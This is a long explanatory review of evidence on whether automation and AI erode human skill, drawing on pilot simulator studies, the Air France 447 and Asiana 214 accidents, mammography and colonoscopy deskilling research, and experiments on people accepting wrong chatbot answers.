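In the navigation test, the pilots had to do without the flight management computer and use radio beacons, working out from a chart where they were and what came next. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it. The table gives some results from both tests, counting only errors large enough to matter in operation.

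| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Following the assigned course by hand on arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Holding the assigned altitude by hand on arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Holding the assigned speed by hand on arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
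| Staying above the minimum permitted altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Flying the charted heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without errors of this kind. Almost all of them could still tune the beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to keep track of where the aircraft was and what it needed to do next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.

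The aviation research most relevant to internal models concerns how pilots keep track of a flight. Holding a course by hand is largely a practised response to an instrument, but keeping track of a flight requires a pilot to maintain a picture of the aircraft's position, predict when it will reach the next point and prepare for what happens there. The flight management computer does most of this and displays the results on a map.

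The division is not absolute, because hand-flying also uses an internal model. In interviews for Ebbatson's thesis, expert pilots said they fly smoothly by hand because they can predict how the aircraft will respond. This model may deteriorate less because pilots learned it thoroughly, or because the aircraft's response lets them correct it within seconds whenever it is wrong.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after secretly switching off the system that normally announces such faults. In one test they blocked the sensors behind every airspeed display, so all the displays showed the same wrong speed. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false reading until the control column vibrated to warn them that the aircraft was close to a stall (a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). Half the pilots set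 off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar faults.

About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. With the flight management computer on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated by themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

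Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along while the computer works and lose them if they let their minds drift. Airline procedures ask pilots to follow along. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for example, the crew is supposed to make its own rough calculation. This resembles the baker writing down her own number, except that the pilots calculate after the computer does.

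The explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. A pilot who was distracted in the simulator would do badly that day whatever his habits over the past ten years. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had measured how well these 16 could navigate when they were new. Attributing their errors to forgetting therefore assumes that they were once good at navigating. An older experiment makes that assumption more reasonable. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. They still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Those people had stopped flying altogether, though, whereas Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had spent an average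 of 13 hours in a cockpit in the previous week.

### Air France 447

A real crew faced a very similar airspeed failure on 1 June 2009, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure speed on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

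The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood that the aircraft was stalling. The co-pilot may have believed it was flying too fast, since an aircraft can shake both in a stall and at too high a speed. But it was falling with its nose up, and the only way to recover was to lower the nose and keep it down.

The stall warning made this harder to work out. It had sounded, but it was designed to go silent when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers treated the other readings as invalid at such low speeds. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. To a pilot who didn't already know that the aircraft was stalled, it would look as if lowering the nose had caused the problem.

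The BEA's list of causes includes the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, the failure to connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure, and the failure to diagnose the stall. Among the contributing factors, it named the fact that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. It also noted that the flight director's commands may have made the wrong actions look right. Automation appears at several points in these findings, but the BEA's account is closer to never-skilling than to skill loss, because it did not find that these pilots once had the necessary skill and lost it by using the autopilot.

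### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent themselves. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only about 43 hours on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

The aircraft was too high, and while trying to correct this, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, that combination put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled the speed, but he believed it was still holding the target of 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

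In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, didn't monitor the airspeed adequately, and took too long to abandon the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, poor descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, fatigue, and inadequate supervision by the instructor. The NTSB thought the crew had failed to watch the airspeed partly because they relied on the automation.

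The Air France crew misunderstood what their aircraft was doing. At San Francisco, the pilot's original mistake was about the tool itself, because he misunderstood when the autothrottle would act. The display in front of him showed the correct speed throughout, but he had little reason to check it if he thought a machine was controlling his speed. Other crews have misunderstood what a system would do with an instruction. At Strasbourg in 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, according to a presentation by the consultancy SA Technologies.

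The same difficulty may appear in the simulator results. When the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases if they were steering by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, but in only 2 of 32 if they also controlled the thrust themselves. Casner and colleagues attribute this to pilots being overwhelmed during a busy phase of flight. But in discussing speed errors earlier in the flight, they also say that pilots may not understand the autothrottle well when they use it without the autopilot. Pilots may need to understand the automation better when they use part of it than when they use all of it or none.

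Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB said that more hand-flying would have made them more proficient and might have helped this pilot notice that he was losing speed, and it recommended that the airline change its policy. It did not say that he had lost manual flying skill through disuse, and he was so new to the aircraft that he had had little chance to develop that skill on it.

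### What regulators have done

Aviation authorities have long required pilots to fly regularly. Casner and colleagues explain that in the United States, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. Regulators based such limits partly on research into forgetting. These limits are less useful with automation, because a pilot can fly several times a week and hardly touch the controls.

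In January 2013, before the Asiana accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. But in 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

Training requirements have become more specific. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall, to fly by hand at low speed and to keep control when the airspeed readings are unreliable. Air France 447 involved all three. In a November 2022 advisory circular, *Flightpath Management*, the FAA asked airlines to treat manual flying, using automatic systems and monitoring as parts of one job, and to give pilots opportunities to practise flying by hand on ordinary flights as well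 as in the simulator. An advisory circular doesn't bind airlines the way a regulation does.

These measures fit the research on hand-flying better than the research on keeping track of a flight. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps following the flight director and the map practises little besides steering. Casner and colleagues doubt that this is enough even to maintain the habit of scanning the instruments. They recommend practising navigation and fault diagnosis directly, possibly on cheap computer-based simulators, or having pilots monitor the automation more actively, though they question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

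### How much the precedent can bear

Fatal accidents per flight fell greatly over the decades in which automation spread. Better engines, training, weather information and collision warnings also contributed, so the trend doesn't show how much of the fall was due to automation. But the trend makes it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. In the formula for joint performance, the person's own accuracy, *h*, may have fallen while the joint score, *S*, rose.

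Accident reports can't settle whether automation erodes pilots' skills, because they cover flights that went wrong and leave out those where an autopilot kept a tired crew on course. Crews also recover when automation fails. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A330 that suddenly pitched down in 2008 because of a fault in a flight-control computer. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying. Their aircraft was highly automated, so automation evidently doesn't always erode skill.

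Simulator studies avoid this selection problem but have others. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Each of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots also flew with a co-pilot who worked for the experimenters and had instructions not to point out anything unusual, whereas a real colleague would have spoken up. The error rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be on a real flight with a full crew and working alarms. The difference between steering and keeping track is more likely to hold on real flights, since the same pilots did both under similar conditions.

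### From the cockpit to AI advice

Someone who asks an AI system which supplier to choose or how to interpret a contract is delegating the kind of mental work that the 747 pilots did badly: gathering information, keeping track of the situation and working out what comes next. In aviation, well-learned physical skills survive years of little practice, but that finding has no obvious equivalent in office work.

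Bainbridge considered computer advice as well as full automation. She wrote that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less coherently than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She also wondered whether a display could be too good, because people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning. An operator who takes everything in without effort may therefore learn little about the plant. She offered this as speculation, but it applies at least as well to a clear summary written by an AI.

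Most people who take advice from AI have far less protection against losing their skills than pilots do. A pilot has to demonstrate a skill before getting a licence, and then again at regular intervals in a simulator where an examiner can switch off the automation. No one regularly tests whether a marketing manager can still plan a campaign without AI. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings depend on pilots having mastered the skills in the first place, and may not hold if airlines put less emphasis on those skills in initial training. Studies of experienced pilots could therefore underestimate the effects of AI on people who start their careers with it.

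The comparison with pilots is too gloomy in one respect, because lack of practice matters less when people have time to make up for it. The Air France crew had only a few minutes to understand their situation, while someone who doubts an AI's recommendation about a contract can usually take an afternoon to look things up and ask a colleague. Bainbridge herself concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

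But first they have to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, as an autopilot does when it disconnects and sounds an alarm. A mistaken recommendation from an AI usually looks just like a correct one, and its consequences may take months to appear or may never reach the person who accepted it. The nearest equivalent in the flying experiments is probably the altimeter that Casner and colleagues tampered with, which gave believable but wrong readings while other altimeters in the cockpit were still correct. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five never checked another altimeter. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked.

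## Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

Like the pilots with the faulty altimeter, a doctor can have a believable wrong answer on the screen while the evidence against it is in plain view. For more than twenty years, medical researchers have studied what doctors do in this situation, mostly using mammograms. They have only recently begun to measure how well doctors work when the software is off, and nearly all of that research concerns colonoscopy.

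### Computer prompts in mammography

In breast screening, a trained reader examines mammograms, which are breast X-rays, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection, which is older than today's AI, marks areas that might be cancer so that the reader doesn't overlook them. One product, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in early evaluations. It also averaged two marks per case, so readers had to dismiss many of them.

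In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without this software, and on average it made no significant difference to their accuracy. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore gave 20 of the same readers 60 new cases, 30 of them women with cancer (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). The software had failed to mark the cancer in 20 of those 30 women. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests.

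Those cancers might have been hard to see, so Alberdi and colleagues showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software. This group caught significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the ones the software had missed. The researchers couldn't randomly assign readers to the groups, because they only thought of the second experiment after seeing the results of the first. But the group without software had fewer radiologists (6 of 19, compared with 12 of 20), so greater expertise probably doesn't explain its better results.

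The readers with software seem to have made errors of omission, taking the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. This may have been less careless than it sounds, because their expectations of the software had been roughly right in the earlier trial, where it marked about 70% of the cancers. In the new set it marked only a third, and the researchers designed the set so that readers wouldn't notice the change.

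In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reexamined the original trial to see whether its average hid opposite effects. They ranked readers by how well each told cancers from normal cases without the software, and ranked cancers by how many readers missed them. The software raised the detection rate for easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 weaker readers, and lowered the rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six best readers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

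The second figure represents about 13 of 90 readings, from six people who each read 15 cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and they call the analysis exploratory. People selected for doing well on one occasion tend to do less well on the next, with or without software. The researchers argue on statistical grounds that this had little influence, but six readers are too few to be sure.

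Later software assesses the image as well as marking suspicious areas. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten cases and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Experience therefore gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions, though because every case came with a suggestion, the experiment doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been right without one.

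Later research on how doctors perform with AI is much more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Sánchez also reports that automation bias persists, since wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Both findings concern doctors using AI, so they don't show whether the doctors' own ability has changed.

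### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for a loss of skill. A doctor (an endoscopist) guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing it back, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a widely used measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

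*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared these AI-free examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

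Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89).

Detection fell much more at some centres than at others. At the two with the highest initial rates, it dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two, rates calculated from the published counts fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good first period followed by an ordinary one could produce this pattern. However, doctors who start with a higher rate also have further to fall if they lose skill.

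The more serious findings didn't become rarer. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they suggest that if the doctors were missing more growths, the extra ones were mainly less dangerous.

### Objections to the Polish study, and the reply

A comment published with the study, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Others thought something besides AI might have caused the fall.

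Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to workload in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may be more tired or hurried. In their list of limitations, Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list who had other reasons for an examination.

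If the extra examinations replaced screening, which the study didn't count, the doctors may not have been much busier, which weakens the objection about workload. But their patients may have been different. People who have been on a waiting list may be less urgent cases, with fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for the examination in 35% of cases before AI and 40% afterwards. Zhou thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remain.

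In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than they found without it but still less than before the software arrived. This doesn't show why detection fell both with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not they were using AI, with the AI making up for only part of the loss.

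Budzyń and colleagues go further, suggesting from the same figures that AI may look good in randomised trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have been using it on other days and have become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI.

Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist, told GI & Hepatology News that his detection rate could vary by eight percentage points or more by chance in a sample this small. He is right about individual doctors. With about 40 examinations each in the first period, a typical doctor's rate would have a standard error of about seven points. But the confidence interval for the fall across all 19 doctors already allows for chance differences between patients and excludes zero, so chance is a weaker objection to the overall result.

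Some critics accepted the fall but questioned the word "deskilling". Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, preferred to call it skill reallocation. They suggested that doctors with AI may spend less effort scanning the picture and more on exposing all of the lining or deciding which growths matter. That could be sensible while the AI is on, but without it, any such gains evidently didn't make up for what the doctors were missing.

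The researchers became more cautious over time. When the study came out, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters that December, they and their colleague Yuichi Mori described the work as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. That description seems fair for a before-and-after comparison.

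### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists carried out these examinations.

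The researchers used cumulative summation to track each group of doctors with a running total. The total moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when she doesn't, with the steps set so that it stays level if she performs as expected. A lasting change in performance changes the slope. In examinations without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived continued to improve, while doctors below 25% showed no significant change.

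The better doctors' improvement is more convincing than it might look, because when researchers sort people by an earlier score, chance alone tends to pull the high scorers down and the low scorers up. But the doctors also gained experience over the three years and may have improved for other reasons, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists, but noted that some of the researchers had developed the software. It also said that the fall in Poland was largest among less experienced endoscopists, which can't be right, since every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

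Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found proportionally more high-grade adenomas, and more than twice the proportion of invasive cancers, without AI than with it. Henry and East suggested that the AI's boxes might distract doctors with trivial growths while they miss dangerous ones.

Part of this difference disappears in the counts in the researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). In two groups of equal size, doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The published percentages, 4.6% and 3.0%, are further apart, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and doctors found more small ones with AI. The difference in cancers, 31 compared with 16, is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute it to differences between the patients that their matching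 didn't remove, since cancers averaging two centimetres across are hard to miss with or without AI. That is plausible, but it also means the two groups were less alike than the researchers intended.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper unassisted test. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three series, the first without AI, the second with it and the third after it was removed. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last.

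Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth they judged to be at least 5 millimetres across. For the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. For the experienced doctors, it changed little, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The researchers concluded that neither group had gained or lost skill by the end.

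This conclusion is more certain than the confidence intervals justify. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last series with the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. For the less experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of six or seven. Neither estimate is adjusted for changes in the kinds of patients the doctors saw.

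The odds ratio is only 1.03, despite the rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, because the statistical model allows for differences between doctors. Most of the apparent rise came from differences in who did the examinations. In the last series, three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations, while two with high detection rates did 112 and 132.

### Why the three studies may disagree

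| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unassisted examinations analysed | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before AI, then on AI-free days | In AI-free rooms, while other rooms had AI | Before AI, then after its removal |
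| Period covered | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one growth judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| Change without AI | Down 6.0 points | Up for high detectors, no significant change for low detectors | No significant change |
| Doctors who never used AI | None | None | None |

The Polish and Norwegian results may differ less than the studies' conclusions do. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors, but the two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold for significance. The figures are reasonably consistent with a modest loss of skill in both countries, or with no loss in Norway and a smaller loss in Poland than the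 headline figure.

The outcome measures also differ. AI mostly helps doctors find very small growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) describes an analysis of 28 randomised trials in which these growths accounted for most of the gain in detection. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) analysed 17,604 colonoscopies and found a gain in small adenomas but not in advanced ones. The Norwegian measure counts only growths of 5 millimetres or more, so if doctors come to leave the smallest ones to the AI, it will miss much of the loss of skill. The Polish doctors' steady rate for advanced adenomas fits this explanation. The Norwegian measure also relies on doctors judging size by eye, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that beginners overestimate it.

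Timing could also matter. The doctors in Poland were alternating between working with and without AI, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But the Japanese doctors also alternated, and their unassisted detection didn't decline. Perhaps three years gave them time to adapt that the Polish doctors didn't have, but nobody has tested this.

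It may also be that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied much on the software. They found no more with it than without it, and some endoscopists disliked its sound signal. A doctor who ignores a tool has little reason to get worse when it is taken away. In that case, the Norwegian result would be weak evidence about doctors who do depend on AI.

None of the studies had a group of doctors who continued to work without AI over the same period, so any change they found could also be due to different patients, a busy winter or three more years of practice. Assigning patients at random doesn't solve this if the same doctors examine both groups. Researchers would have to assign doctors or whole centres to work with or without AI, then switch it off for everyone and compare the two groups. Budzyń and colleagues have called for a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor works under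 both conditions in random order. Such a trial would also need a long enough gap between the two conditions for any effect of the AI to wear off.

### Doctors who learn the job with AI

AI could plausibly help beginners learn. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out, so she can't learn from the mistake. If the AI draws a box around a growth she was about to pass, she knows immediately that she missed it. This only works if she is searching for herself before the box appears. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will instead learn to look for boxes and never develop the search patterns of a good endoscopist, which would be never-skilling.

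The study with the most suitable comparison found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, across 6,000 patients. Once they were working independently, the AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). They also found more of the flat growths known as sessile lesions and took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera.

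The interval is misleadingly narrow because it reflects the thousands of patients rather than the six people who were trained. One or two unusually careful doctors in the AI group could account for the whole difference. The longer withdrawal time might be a good habit they picked up from working with AI, or those doctors might have worked that way anyway.

The less experienced doctors in Norway are a useful check because each of them served as their own comparison. They found more growths while they had AI, but there is no clear sign that they kept the gain after the AI was removed. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started, so their results don't show what happens to someone who has AI from the first day.

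Evidence about what trainees retain is even scarcer in radiology. Savardi and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight radiology residents to score lung damage from Covid-19 on 150 chest X-rays. The residents worked without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always available. They made smaller errors with AI support and could often resist the AI's mistakes. But the researchers used "deskilling" to mean automation bias, and they didn't test whether months of working with AI had changed what the residents could do alone.

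Although the evidence on deskilling is still limited, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. The curriculum, which experts agreed on through a formal process, covers how to keep one's competence as well as how to acquire it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Even if deskilling is rare, hospitals need those records to tell which of their doctors it affects.

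### Knowledge, search or vigilance

Even if the fall in Poland was real and AI caused it, the detection rate wouldn't show what had changed in the doctors. They might have become worse at recognising a flat, pale adenoma, which would be a loss of knowledge. They might recognise one as well as ever but move their eyes around the screen less. They might also have been less alert or in more of a hurry.

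As Bhuta points out, a doctor can miss a growth because it never came into view or because the doctor didn't notice it on the screen. Detection software can help only with growths that are on the screen. If AI damages the skill it replaces, doctors should miss more of the growths that appear on the screen but handle the camera as well as before. The Polish researchers had no video analysis to check this, and no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. Spending a few seconds less on each fold of the bowel would be enough to lower the detection rate, even if the doctors' ability hadn't changed.

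Some experimental evidence suggests that doctors search images differently when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022), in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. These results fit their suggestion that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible. But the eye-tracking study measured behaviour with the AI on, and nobody has shown that the narrower search continues when it is off.

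Doctors who have been recognising adenomas for decades are unlikely to forget what they look like in three months, particularly as they still see them on most working days. Attention can change much faster. If the loss also disappears soon after the AI is removed, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest it might, habit or vigilance would be a better explanation than lost knowledge. Researchers could test this more directly by asking doctors to identify growths in recorded videos, tracking their eyes on AI-free days, and testing them again a few weeks later.

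The doctors in the three colonoscopy studies were not asked what they expected to find or how they explained what they had missed. The studies therefore provide no evidence on whether doctors stop revising their beliefs when they credit a result to the AI.

There is very little comparable evidence outside endoscopy. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. His main findings rest on nine studies, and only the Polish one measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. His search was selective, and he doesn't claim to have found everything. Even so, we would have to infer mostly from colonoscopy whether years of AI support have made a radiologist better or worse at reading a scan alone.

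## How often do people accept wrong advice from AI, and do they notice?

In experiments, researchers can give people wrong AI advice on purpose, whereas in hospital studies they have to wait for the AI to make mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues did this with radiologists, and others have since done it with chatbots and members of the public. Most of these experiments last an hour or less, so they show how people behave while using the AI, but not how years of use affect them.

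### Wrong answers to short puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

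In the first of three studies, 121 people answered questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) shown next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation in both cases.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the rest.

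The 80% figure covers only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. If we include the rest, people adopted about 42% of the wrong answers it gave or would have given. Many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since those working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and only wanted confirmation would still count as a case of surrender.

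The change in scores is a better measure of the harm. People working alone got 45.8% of questions right, while people with a chatbot got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. Assuming the chatbot made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, the drop was about 27 percentage points on questions where they did. When the chatbot was set to be right, the score rose to 71.0%. Overall, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time did slightly better than people without one.

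These people had no particular reason to expect so many errors, but they could have checked the answers using only the questions. For example, if the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. So following the wrong answer was over-reliance, at least for people able to solve the puzzles.

In the second study, a 30-second limit lowered people's scores with and without AI, but there was no clear evidence that it made them less selective about which advice to follow. The third study tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right.

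| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Wrong answers followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers. They also followed slightly more of its right ones, so they were probably checking the answers rather than just becoming more suspicious. This suggests that many people in the other group could have caught the errors but didn't try. Even with the bonus and feedback, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than they did on their own. They got 63.3% right with the chatbot and 64.2% without it, so overall it no longer helped them.

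The study combined the bonus with the feedback, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. The feedback also showed people only whether they were right, not why. Because the seven puzzles were different, people could learn from this that the chatbot was unreliable, but not much about how to solve the next puzzle.

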